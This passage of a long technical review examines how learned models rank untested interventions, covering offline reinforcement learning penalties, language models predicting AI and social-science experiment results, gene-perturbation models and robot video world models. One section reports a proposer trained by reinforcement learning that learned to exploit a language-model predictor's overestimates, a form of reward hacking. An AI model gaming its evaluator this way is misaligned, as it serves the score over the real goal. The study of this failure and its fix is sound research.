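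The size of the penalty is hard to choose. In the table, multiplying the error by 0, 1, 2 or 4 gives four different winners, and we can't tell from the records which is right. *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that nobody can realistically tune how closely a new policy should follow the old one without trying out the new policy, because this requires knowing when the evaluation has stopped being reliable. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers often tuned supposedly offline methods with extensive, undocumented tests in the real environment. Published results may therefore overstate how well such methods work when testing is impossible.

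The error estimates can also fail. A common approach is to train several networks and use the spread of their predictions to measure uncertainty, but the spread can be small when they all make the same mistake. If their predictions drift towards the same constant far from the data, the spread would be smallest where the predictions are least reliable. Kim and colleagues note that such estimates can be unreliable for deep networks. In the Design-Bench results, using the lowest of several models' predictions barely raised gradient ascent's score on the ant task.

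### Penalising distance from the data

A model can also learn to give low values to unfamiliar options in the first place. Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

α × (average Q-value of proposed actions − average Q-value of recorded actions).

The proposed actions include random ones and those the current policy would take. Training therefore lowers the values of actions that appear among the proposals but not in the records. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical range of 1 to 10 for α, which sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty removes the need for a separate uncertainty estimate, but the resulting policy avoids regions the records cover poorly even if their true value is high, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. If a town had records of only undisturbed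 junctions, a strong enough penalty would always favour doing nothing.

Other methods penalise an option for being far from the nearest recorded one, which requires a distance measure that reflects what affects the outcome. Counting changed map squares would be a poor measure for OBOE's games. Shifting all the waste in Cleanup changes many more squares than adding a wall in Harvest, but the networks' choices were far better for shifting waste than for adding walls.

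### Limiting the search

The analyst can instead consider fewer options, for example by asking engineers for a short list or stopping an automated search after a few steps. When all errors are the same size, the loss is relatively small. In the first example, cutting the list from 100 candidates to 16 lowers the winner's expected true value from 1.77 to 1.25. When the excluded candidates have the largest errors, the result can improve, as it did with the ten familiar candidates.

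A short list may leave out the best option. It also doesn't remove the need to estimate uncertainty, because deciding what to exclude requires judging where the model is unreliable. Engineers may know things that the records don't contain, such as how roundabouts work in other towns, so their judgement is a useful check on the model's predictions. But if they use those predictions to choose the list, they may include the options the model overestimates most.

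## How well do language models rank experiments that have not been run?

OBOE's networks learned only from undisturbed games, whereas language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn from text that describes many experiments and their results. Researchers have compared language models' predictions with measured outcomes mainly in AI research and social science. The AI experiments test changes to how a model is built, trained or run, and the social science experiments test messages and other treatments on thousands of people.

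### Predicting the results of AI experiments

Testing one change to a small language model can take dozens of hours on an expensive chip, while asking another language model to predict the result costs less than a dollar. Wang and colleagues call a model used this way a *research world model*. They tested the idea on 2,653 records of their own experiments, which had taken 171,862 hours on H100 chips.

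The records come from nine *research environments*, each with a fixed starting recipe, budget and way of scoring results. In six, every experiment trains a small language model from scratch. In two others, experiments train existing models further in mathematics or programming, and in the last, they make a finished model run faster. An intervention is a change to the starting recipe, such as a different learning-rate schedule, and its gain is the improvement over the unchanged recipe.

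The predictor was Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic. Wang and colleagues did not retrain it. They gave it a description of the environment, the proposed change and, in some tests, records of past experiments, then asked it to predict the median gain. Two simpler methods used the same records. *Nearest neighbours* uses the median gain of the most similar past interventions as its prediction. *Ridge regression* gives each feature of an intervention a weight, keeps the weights small, and adds them up to get its prediction.

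The table shows the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured gains when the records came from the same environment.

| Environment | Records given | Interventions tested | Claude, no records | Nearest neighbours | Ridge | Claude, with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3-100M (language model) | 320 | 160 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Diffusion language model | 536 | 125 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
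| Mathematics training | 180 | 100 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Programming training | 34 | 115 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Running speed | 457 | 98 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The records raised Claude's average correlation from 0.506 to 0.774. Even 34 records helped in the programming environment, where nearest neighbours did worse than Claude did without any records.

Wang and colleagues also had each method choose 3 interventions from random pools of 16. Giving Claude the records reduced its regret@3, the gain lost by missing the best candidate in the pool, by an average of 58%. But the method that ordered interventions best did not always have the lowest regret. In the running-speed environment, Claude with records had the highest correlation and an average error about a tenth of the others', but its regret was 2.5 tokens per second, compared with 1.6 for nearest neighbours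 and 2.1 for ridge regression.

### Records from somewhere else

In a harder test, the predictor received no records from the target environment. Wang and colleagues took each of five language-model recipes in turn as the target and supplied 244 records from the other four. They removed the 71 test interventions and any near-duplicates from those records so that the predictor could not look up how almost the same change had turned out elsewhere. They describe this precaution only for the cross-environment test, so near-duplicates may have made the same-environment test easier.

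Performance here is measured in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model uses to encode each byte of text. The table gives regrets in thousandths of a bit per byte.

| Target | Correlation, no records | Correlation, with records | Regret@3, random choice | Regret@3, nearest neighbours | Regret@3, no records | Regret@3, with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3-100M | 0.69 | 0.83 | 13.1 | 4.74 | 4.27 | 2.24 |
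| OLMo3-190M | 0.72 | 0.78 | 8.4 | 1.60 | 1.64 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 15.1 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| Marin | 0.42 | 0.50 | 10.7 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Nanochat | 0.57 | 0.71 | 8.3 | 15.3 | 4.94 | 2.22 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.73 | 11.1 | 4.62 | 2.51 | 1.20 |

The average correlation rose from 0.628 to 0.729, and the average regret fell by 52%. Regret rose only for Marin, from 0.74 to 0.79, although its correlation also improved. The increase in regret is far too small to matter, because retraining Marin's unchanged recipe with different random seeds gave scores with a standard deviation of 3.4.

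Seeing the records improved Claude's choices by an average of 1.3 thousandths of a bit, less than the seed-to-seed standard deviation, which ranged from 3.4 to 5.7 thousandths across the five recipes. Most of the benefit over random choice came from what Claude already knew, since it had removed 77% of the regret before seeing any records.

The environments were also fairly alike. All five involve training conventional language models of broadly similar size, and two of those models are versions of the same one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge they have no evidence of transfer between more distant kinds of work, such as from training a model to making it run faster.

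### The optimiser that was already there

Records from other environments can mislead, as one prediction for Nanochat shows. The candidate was a variant of Muon, an optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training). Most similar changes in the other environments had helped, so nearest neighbours predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte. But Nanochat's starting recipe already used Muon, so the change replaced one version of Muon with another, and it made the model worse by 0.036. Claude, with no records, predicted that the change would make it worse by 0.035.

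Pearl and Bareinboim's selection diagrams would mark this difference between the environments. The nearest-neighbour method could not use that information, because it matched interventions by their descriptions and carried over the old gains. A town could make the same mistake by copying a neighbour's successful right-turn lane at a junction that already has one. Across Nanochat as a whole, the method ranked interventions slightly in the wrong direction, with a correlation of −0.17, and its regret was nearly twice that of random choice.

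### Do better models make up for missing records?

Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models on OLMo3-100M. Without records, the models' correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62. With records from the same environment, they ranged from 0.64 to 0.90, so the worst model with records beat the best model without them. Longer reasoning helped Claude much less than records did. Raising its reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased its correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting increased it to 0.89. This comparison covers only one environment, with 320 records of closely related experiments.

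The advantage lasted when the predictor could learn from its own choices. In five simulated research projects on OLMo3-100M, each method picked three interventions in each of eight rounds and saw their results before the next round. The best gain found was 15.8% larger when starting with 244 records from the same environment than when starting with none, and 11.6% larger when starting with records from other environments.

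*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models without giving them any records. Three language models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning competitions, then carried them out. Five models predicted the score after each change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the ideas, and the correlation between its predicted score changes and the actual ones was 0.70 (R² = 0.49). Under the normal-distribution model used earlier to estimate the gain from choosing, its top-ranked idea should yield about 70% of the gain from the best idea, compared with 36% for the weakest model, Kimi K3.

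More reasoning made a larger difference here, raising the correlation for Opus 5.5 from about 0.59 to 0.70. Accuracy also varied a lot between tasks. GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, had an R² of 0.81 on one and 0.02 on another, so a good average is weak evidence that a model will be accurate on the next task. The ideas were probably easier to tell apart than those on a real list, because the researchers had asked for half of them to make the score worse.

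Models' predictions are too large for someone choosing an idea, who knows the predicted change and wants to estimate the actual one. On average, the actual change is only about 60% to 80% of the prediction. This estimate comes from figures published by Bansal and colleagues, who conclude that every model underestimates the size of changes. They fitted a line that gives the predicted change for each actual change. Its slope was 0.61 for Opus 5.5, so an actual improvement of 2 units went with a prediction of about 1.2. Fitting the line the other way round, to give the actual change for each prediction, produces a slope equal to R² divided by the published slope, or 0.49/0.61 = 0.80. The other four models' figures imply slopes of 0.62 to 0.72. Predictions can be too small by the first measure and too large by the second because uncertain predictions miss some large effects and include others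 that do not occur.

### How far does this extend?

Earlier studies mostly asked models to choose between two options. Bansal and colleagues cite two of these studies. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, by Zheng and colleagues, tested models on competition programs. The models picked the better program more often than chance but made many mistakes. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, by Wen and colleagues, tested models on research ideas, and models trained further on past outcomes did best.

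Such training can also improve predictions of scores. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model trained on the results of running machine-learning programs. The model predicted such results better than much larger general-purpose models did. It also did better than looking up the record of a similar program, partly because a one-line difference can produce a completely different error.

A trained forecaster may still fail on a different kind of experiment. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a forecaster trained on past runs scored 0.68 on ordinary training and fine-tuning runs but −0.31 on reinforcement learning runs. Assuming that the last observed value will not change scores 0, so the forecaster did worse than that on reinforcement learning.

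Models are getting better overall at predicting the results of AI experiments. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose experiments, reports that models have closed half the gap between the error of a baseline that repeats the last score and the error that no predictor could remove. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence that models predict such results with limited accuracy and poorly calibrated confidence. A laboratory that trusted only the confident predictions would therefore avoid fewer errors than it might expect.

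### Training a model to please the predictor

Wang and colleagues' predictors ranked candidates that came from other processes. The task changes if a second model learns to propose whatever the predictor rates highly. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train such a proposer, with predicted gains as its reward. The predictor was a fixed language model with 100 real experimental records in its prompt.

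Early in training, this predictor picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time. By the end, it was right 37% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The proposer had moved towards ideas that the predictor overestimated. For example, the predictor rated one optimiser change for Nanochat at between +0.7 and +1.25 on a standardised scale, but its true value was −1.46. This change went from 30% to 79% of the Nanochat proposals.

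Lin and colleagues prevented most of this decline by occasionally running the highest-rated proposals and adding the results to the predictor's records. Final accuracy was 61%, and the bad optimiser change fell to 8% of proposals. Part of that difference could have come from the two proposers suggesting different things, so they also had the predictor score the same proposals with each set of records. Late in training, accuracy was 61% with the updated records and 46% with the original ones.

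Testing the highest-rated proposals led to an average gain of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte on new tasks, compared with 10.8 from testing the same number of randomly chosen proposals. Random tests can miss the overestimated proposals, which are the ones training is about to reinforce.

### Simulating people in survey experiments

Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer published the largest test using experiments on people in *Nature* in 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments with nationally representative US samples, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. All were preregistered, meaning the researchers who ran them had recorded their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that worked.

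Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, a description of an imaginary respondent, the text that real participants had read, and the survey question, and had it predict the answer. They repeated this for many imaginary respondents and compared the average answers between conditions. If simulated support for a policy averages 3.5 out of 7 without a message and 3.9 with it, the predicted effect is 0.4. If real support averages 4.5 and 4.7, the real effect is 0.2. Comparing conditions cancels the model's error in the general level of support, but not its error in the effect.

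*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, using a slightly different set of 476 effects. The predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

The predicted effects were also about twice as large as the real ones, as the economist Steve Bickley notes in a commentary on the *Nature* paper. This doesn't change their ranking, but a campaign predicted to raise vaccination by 4 percentage points may raise it by only 2, which could be too little to cover its cost. Halving the predictions would correct this on average if the new campaigns resemble those in the archive.

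Bickley reports that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. The model did well across demographic groups overall, but was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. A campaign chosen for its predicted effect on the whole population could therefore be a worse choice for groups the model simulates less accurately.

### A high correlation can hide poor choices

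A correlation across 70 experiments does not show how well the model ranks the options within a single experiment. In this invented example, two experiments each compare three messages.

| | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling, actual effect | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Recycling, predicted effect | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Taxes, actual effect | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Taxes, predicted effect | 13 | 12 | 11 |

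Across all six messages, the correlation is 0.95, because the model correctly predicts that opinions on taxes are easier to change. Within each experiment, it ranks the messages in exactly the wrong order, so a planner using it to choose a recycling message would pick the worst one. *MLE-World* reports a milder form of this problem in AI research, where the task alone is enough to predict many programs' scores.

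*Megastudies* come closer to a planner's problem because they test many interventions at once on the same outcome. Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 15 of them, with 606 effects. The correlations were lower than for the survey experiments but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts, a fairly demanding comparison because pooling averages out individual forecasters' mistakes. Some of the drop may come from chance variation in the results. If a megastudy's interventions all work about equally well, chance will determine much of their measured order, and even a perfect forecast of the true effects would correlate weakly with it.

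The correlation *within* a list is the one that matters to a planner. If it is 0.4 rather than 0.85, picking the top-ranked option should yield about 40% of the possible gain instead of 85%. That may still be worthwhile when the predictions cost almost nothing.

Ashokkumar and colleagues used their archives to assess how well a language model could choose interventions, including harmful ones. They tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write such posts may still help someone pick the most damaging ones from an existing set.

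Other studies suggest which effects are hardest to predict. *The AI interviewer* reports that Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. A planner who combines two successful messages needs to know whether they interact. The same source reports that Chen and colleagues predicted the results of 276 field experiments in economics with about 78% accuracy, and it lists complex social issues among the cases that might limit such predictions.

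### How new were these options to the models?

A language model's training data may include the results it is supposed to predict. This problem, called *leakage*, would make the model appear better at forecasting than it is. Hewitt and colleagues checked for it by separately analyzing unpublished studies, which could not have been in GPT-4's training data. The correlation for these was 0.90, slightly higher than for the whole archive. The *Nature* version also found high correlations for studies that had not been published or posted online by the training cutoff.

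That is good evidence against memorised results as the main explanation. But an unpublished experiment can still closely resemble published ones, and a model may have read about hundreds of attempts to change Americans' opinions with a short text. The check therefore supports using models to rank new messages of this sort, but gives much less support for using them to rank, say, a new voting system. Bickley suggests that simulated respondents may be especially unreliable for emerging issues and for people who are poorly represented online.

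Wang and colleagues guarded against leakage differently, by running all the experiments themselves, so Claude could not have read the results in earlier publications. They also removed near-duplicates from the other environments' records, which were another possible source of leakage. The interventions were still of familiar types, and Claude had presumably read a great deal about optimisers and learning rates. That may not matter for a research team that mostly tries variations on known methods.

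The competitions that Bansal and colleagues used are a less secure test, since all eight are past contests on Kaggle, where competitors often discuss what worked. One task was to predict which online requests for free pizza would succeed. The most valuable idea in the examples they list was to add an input showing whether the data named the person who gave the pizza, which almost gives away the answer. Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 2.96 units and Kimi K3 predicted a loss of 0.54, while the actual gain was 2.75. Opus 5.5 could have inferred the gain from the column's name or learned it from an old discussion of the contest.

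If a test uses publication dates to exclude studies the model may have seen in training, repeating it with a newer model requires newer experiments. A study that was unpublished when GPT-4's training ended may be in the training data of a model released in 2026, and so may articles that report how well GPT-4 predicted it.

The training data that causes leakage can also make a language model useful to the town. The town's own records contain no roundabouts, but the model's training data probably includes many reports of towns that built their first one. The model would still need details of this junction, which is new to it, to detect when something about the starting point changes the intervention's effect, as Claude did with Nanochat.

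## How well do learned models rank untested gene perturbations and robot policies?

Biologists can switch thousands of genes on or off and measure what each change does to a cell. Robotics researchers can run several policies on the same tasks and count the successes. Both groups can hide all the results for some gene changes or policies, have a model predict them, and compare its predictions with the real results. So far, deep networks have struggled to beat very simple predictions of the effects of gene changes, while video models have often ranked small sets of robot policies well.

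### Predicting what a gene does

Cells *express*, or use, their genes at different levels, and sequencing can measure these levels for thousands of genes in a single cell. A *perturbation* is a deliberate change to a cell, often made with CRISPR, a tool that can raise or lower the activity of a chosen gene. Researchers perturb different genes in different cells, then compare those cells with untreated controls. The outcome is a list of changes in expression rather than a single number like a return. The roughly 20,000 human genes form about 200 million possible pairs, so laboratories would like to predict which pairs are worth testing.

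Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models. Five were *foundation models*, which learn from data on large collections of cells before researchers adapt them to a task. One test used data from an experiment that raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 gene pairs in a line of cancer cells. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues trained the models on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then had them predict the effects of the other 62 pairs, using five random splits of the pairs.

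They compared the models with two baselines that use no data on pairs. The *no-change* baseline predicts the same expression as in control cells. The *additive* baseline adds the effects of the two genes:

ŷ<sub>AB</sub> = y<sub>A</sub> + y<sub>B</sub> − y<sub>control</sub>,

where each y is the logarithm of expression. If gene A doubles the expression of some other gene and gene B triples it, the prediction for both together is a sixfold increase. This is a cruder assumption than that of the span theorem, which lets effects add up in a hidden space.

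All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline. That baseline cannot predict *interactions*, where a pair's effect differs from the sum of the two genes' separate effects, so a deep model could still have been useful there. About 4% of the combinations of perturbed pair and measured gene showed an interaction. But no model found them better than the no-change baseline, which in effect flags an interaction wherever the additive prediction is far from the control level. The deep models rarely predicted that two genes would have an effect larger than the sum of their separate effects, and were usually wrong when they did.

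Predicting a gene that nobody has perturbed requires some description of it. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested this on three datasets with two more baselines. The *mean* baseline predicts the average result of all the perturbations in the training data. The other is a linear model,

Y ≈ GWP<sup>T</sup> + b,

where each row of G describes a measured gene, each row of P describes a perturbed gene, W links the two, and b is the mean. None of the deep models consistently beat either baseline.

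The one approach that consistently beat all the others was also linear. It described each perturbed gene by the effects of perturbing it in a different cell line, so these genes were not completely untested. Descriptions learned from large cell atlases gave only a small benefit over random ones. This fits the earlier argument that observing a system is a poor substitute for intervening in it.

### Why an average can score so well

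The mean baseline gives every untested gene the same prediction, so it can't rank them. Its good scores come partly from effects that many perturbations share. *Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025) measured such effects in ten datasets. In one, 46% of perturbed cells were in G1, an early phase of the cell cycle, compared with 25% of control cells. A model can predict this shared shift without learning anything about a particular gene.

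In this invented example, two perturbations change the expression of four genes, and a model predicts their average both times.

| | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 | Gene 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation A | 5 | −2 | 2 | −5 |
| Perturbation B | 3 | −2 | 4 | −5 |
| Prediction for both | 4 | −2 | 3 | −5 |

The prediction has a correlation of 0.98 with each true result, but an effect that all the candidates share does not help rank them. The model rates these two candidates as equal, although a laboratory that wants to raise gene 3 should choose B.

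For untested single genes, the average of all perturbed cells correlated more strongly with the measured changes than the predictions of three established deep models did, on all ten datasets. When Viñas Torné and colleagues focused on effects specific to each perturbation, some methods partly recovered the effects of groups of genes with related functions. That might be enough to choose which group to study, but not which gene within it.

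### When a lower error means a worse answer

Tests that hold out genes at random may leave close relatives of those genes in the training data. In *VCBench*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared random selection with a harder test that held out genes whose proteins were less similar to those of the training genes. They averaged the results from nine models, including three simple reference models.

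On the less familiar genes, the mean squared error was about 10% lower. But the models were worse at identifying which genes a perturbation affects most. The overlap between the 50 genes with the strongest predicted response and the 50 with the strongest measured response was 23% smaller.

A model's error can fall even when it finds fewer of the affected genes, if perturbing less familiar genes has weaker effects. Suppose perturbing a familiar gene changes 50 of 2,000 measured genes by 1 unit each. A model predicts 30 of these changes exactly and almost no change elsewhere, so its mean squared error is about 20/2,000, or 0.0100. Perturbing an unfamiliar gene also changes 50 genes, but by only 0.8 units each, and the model predicts 23 of these changes exactly. Its error is about 27 × 0.64/2,000, or 0.0086. This is 14% lower, although the model found 23% fewer of the affected genes.

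*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 methods, 25 datasets and 24 metrics, and its results fit this explanation. Predicted expression levels agreed best with measured ones when a perturbation had very little effect, while scores based on the *change* in expression improved when the effect was larger.

The best model also depended on the metric. In Mao and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar cancer cell lines, PRNet was best at identifying the affected genes, while BioLORD was best at predicting expression levels. In a test on new drugs, two models predicted the direction of change correctly for about 81% of the affected genes, but their predicted responses were less than 30% of the true size. A simple additive model came closest to the overall size but got the direction right only 49% of the time, no better than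 chance.

Even for a single model, the choice of training method involved a trade-off. Mao and colleagues trained PRNet to match either individual expression values or their overall distribution. Matching the distribution raised its accuracy on direction from 79% to 88% but lowered its overlap on the top 50 genes from 14% to 4%. A laboratory looking for a drug's main targets would want the version trained to match individual values, even though it is less accurate on direction.

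Most of these metrics concern the order of genes within one perturbation's response. Someone deciding what to perturb needs to rank perturbations by their effect on one outcome, such as how much each raises a particular protein. A model could do well at either task and badly at the other.

### The case for deep models

Some of the disappointing results may be due to the metrics. Mao and colleagues cite *Deep learning perturbation models can outperform baselines on calibrated metrics* (Miller and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that metrics focused on each perturbation's own effects can reveal advantages that other metrics miss. Li, You and colleagues also found that the deep model PerturbNet was best at recovering affected genes, both for untested single genes and for combinations. But fine-tuned foundation models tended to predict responses too close to the average, and no method worked consistently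 on new cell types.

Deep models may also need more perturbation data. In *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models*, Miladinovic, Höppe and colleagues (2025) combined experiments that differed in what they perturbed, what they measured and which cells they used. Their model predicted results better than existing methods in every setting they tested, and it improved with more training data. The simple baseline in their main comparison predicted no change, which is usually easier to beat than predicting the mean because it misses the shift that perturbations share.

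The model built by Miladinovic and colleagues can make predictions for a new combination of perturbation and setting only if each appears somewhere in its training data. It can still help in choosing among known drugs. The researchers used it to rank clinical-stage drugs by how much it predicted each would raise the expression of PKD1, a gene involved in an inherited kidney disease. Simvastatin and other statins came near the top. Earlier evidence was mixed. Statins had raised the gene's expression in pancreatic cancer cells, but another study found no significant change in mice given a different statin.

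Adding training data can also make predictions worse. When Mao and colleagues added one dataset, all six of their measures improved on average for a separate target study. Adding a different dataset from the same original source made all six worse, even though every experiment used the same cell line.

### Running a robot policy inside a video model

The robot policies in this research take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the banana in the box", and output movements. Testing them is slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which 2,500 test runs took 100 hours of human work. A *video world model* offers a way to do much of this testing without a robot. It is a neural network trained on recordings of robots to generate the next camera images from the previous ones and the robot's actions.

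To test a policy, researchers give it a real image of the starting scene. The policy chooses a movement, the world model generates the images that should follow, and the policy uses those to choose its next movement. A person or another AI model then watches the generated video and judges whether the robot completed the task. Researchers repeat this to predict each policy's success rate. Here the untried option is the policy and the environment stays the same, whereas OBOE changed the game and kept the players' policies fixed.

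In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested eight policies this way, starting from images of real test scenes. They generated 4,186 videos and had GPT-4o score the progress in each from 0 to 5. If an object vanished because of an error in the video, the policy kept the credit it had already earned. The resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with a leaderboard based on real robots. The whole evaluation took 100 hours on an H100 chip.

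Other studies replay movements instead. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran four policies in a conventional simulator, then gave the recorded movements to their world model to see whether it would predict the same outcomes. *OSCAR* (Wu and Gao, 2026) and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) did the same with recordings from real robots. These studies test the video model but don't rank untried policies, because each policy has to run before anyone can replay its movements. Replay can also make outcomes easier to predict, because later movements may reflect them. For example, if an arm goes back to the table for a second attempt, its first grasp probably missed.

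In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) ran three policies in five world models on 17 tasks. The table compares the results. Pearson correlation is the ordinary correlation between predicted and measured success rates.

| Study | Policies | Movements | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | 8 | Chosen inside the model | Real robots | Spearman 0.970 |
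| Wu and Gao | 7 | Replayed | Real robots | Spearman 0.750 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 | Replayed | Real robots | Pearson 0.983 |
| Li, Li and colleagues | 4 | Replayed | Simulator | Spearman 0.937 |
| Scardecchia and Yang | 3 | Chosen inside the model | Real robots | Pearson 0.49 to 0.62 |

Scardecchia and Yang's correlations are for their standard setting, in which the world model refines each image in ten steps. Using two steps takes less compute, but the correlation for three of the five models fell to between 0.15 and 0.21. The other two models, which were trained in a way that made the next image easier to predict, had correlations of 0.51 and 0.67. A team could therefore lose most of the information in a ranking by changing a setting that appears to affect only speed.

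Picture quality can also be misleading. Ma and colleagues compared automatic measures of video quality with human ratings of whether each video showed the right outcome. World models that produced steadier backgrounds tended to get *worse* ratings (correlation −0.45). A completely static video has a perfectly steady background, but it doesn't reflect the robot's movements, so it predicts the same result for every option, like the mean baseline for genes. Short videos can also look good because errors take time to build up, as each generated image becomes part of the input for later ones.

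### Successes that never happened

World models sometimes show a robot succeeding when it should fail. For instance, the gripper closes beside a block, but the block rises with it. Li, Li and colleagues attribute such *hallucinated successes* to training data that contains mostly successful demonstrations and few missed grasps. In their comparison, the policies failed in 144 of 240 runs. An earlier world model, Ctrl-World, showed 26 of those failures (18%) as successes, while DreamTrue showed 12 (8%).

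These errors favour weak policies, which fail more often and so have more failures to turn into successes. If a policy's true success rate is p and the model turns a share h of failures into successes, the predicted rate is

p + (1 − p)h,

ignoring any real successes that the model misses. With h = 0.18, a policy that succeeds 10% of the time appears to succeed 26% of the time, while one that succeeds 80% of the time rises only to 84%. The gap between them shrinks from 70 points to 57. The line that Li, Li and colleagues fitted to Ctrl-World's results has the same pattern. It overestimates a policy that never succeeds by about 9 points and one that always succeeds by less than 1.

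If h, the share of failures that the model shows as successes, is the same for every policy, the predicted ranking is still correct. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both of the world models it compared made tasks look easier than they were, but this optimism alone need not spoil a ranking. However, h can differ between policies that fail in different ways. Suppose policy A succeeds 40% of the time and usually fails by narrowly missing the object, and the model shows 40% of its failures as successes. Policy B succeeds 50% of the time and usually fails by picking up the wrong object, and the model shows only 5% of its failures as successes. The predicted success rates are 64% for A and 52.5% for B, so the worse policy ranks first. The optimiser's curse also makes a team choosing from a long list more likely to pick a policy whose failures look like successes.

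Success rates alone may not reveal this problem. *WorldFailBench* (2026) therefore compares world models with a simulator or a real robot on how often each type of failure occurs and at what stage of the task. It tested seven world models and found differences even for the one that tracked success rates best.

To reduce hallucinated successes, Li, Li and colleagues altered recorded movements so that some grasps would miss, then had their world model generate videos of the results. They had no real videos of these altered movements, so they trained a second model on human judgements of generated videos to recognise implausible events, such as an object rising without support. They then rewarded the world model for avoiding such events. On 160 altered movements, the share of videos with an implausible interaction fell from 48% to 6%.

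### Rankings of a handful of policies

A high correlation is weaker evidence when there are few policies to rank. A random order of three policies is right one time in six. With seven, a random order would match or beat Wu and Gao's correlation of 0.750 about 3% of the time. That is reasonable evidence that their model does better than chance, but how much better remains very uncertain.

Wu and Gao tested three versions of their model, each of which received the robot's movements in a different form. A ranking whose only error was swapping two neighbouring policies would have a rank correlation of 0.96. All three versions scored 0.75 or less, so each put more than one pair of policies in the wrong order. The version with the lowest rank correlation, 0.643, had the highest Pearson correlation, 0.867, so the best model depended on the metric, as it did with genes.

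Some studies get more data points by counting each policy on each task separately. Li, Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.937 across 24 conditions, but these are four policies on three tasks, each with an easy and a hard version. Part of the correlation could come from predicting which tasks are hard, which would not help anyone choose a policy. Each condition also had only ten runs. *Persistent Robot World Models* used only five real runs per policy and task, so chance could easily change the measured order that a model is supposed to match.

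### Why were policies easier to rank than genes?

Part of the difference comes from the scoring. The robot studies mostly test whether a model can order a few success rates, while the gene studies test whether it can predict changes in thousands of genes. Robot success rates are also averaged over many runs, so unrelated errors in individual videos partly cancel. Jeon and colleagues found that agreement with the real leaderboard improved as they added trials. Repeating a gene prediction would not correct a model's error about what that gene does.

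A new policy may also differ less from the training data than a new gene does. The world model receives the robot's exact movements, and reaching for a cup looks much the same whichever policy is in control. The hallucinated successes occurred in failed grasps that the recordings rarely contained. A description of a gene's protein, by contrast, leaves out much of what determines the gene's effect on the rest of the cell.

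Robot policies are harder to rank in one respect, because a world model has to predict a long sequence in which early errors affect all later predictions. A gene model usually predicts the final state in one step, as OBOE did.

The evidence about genes is also more thorough, with hundreds of held-out perturbations and comparisons with baselines that have shown some models to be weak. A similar baseline for robots would rank policies by their success on other tasks. If that baseline already ranks them nearly correctly, a high correlation is weak evidence that the video model adds anything.

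## How can a ranking be checked and used before anyone relies on it?

The most direct check is to have the model rank changes whose results are known but were not used to build it. The council has no such changes in its own records, but it might collect before-and-after counts from 60 junction changes in nearby towns. It can use all 60 to test a model that was trained only on undisturbed traffic, as OBOE's networks were trained only on undisturbed games. If the analyst uses some of the 60 to train the model or choose between versions of it, only the rest can serve as a test.

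### Hold out whole families of changes

Holding out ordinary episodes tests only how well a model predicts the baseline environment. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) tuned methods for predicting engineering outcomes using only data from the original conditions. Improvements in validation correlated with improvements on new data of the same kind (0.33), but hardly at all with improvements on data from a new regime, such as higher speeds or an unseen fault (0.04). For one method, tuning raised the share of true values inside its 95% intervals from 25% to 72% on heating data, but lowered it from 100% to 54% on data from ship turbines.

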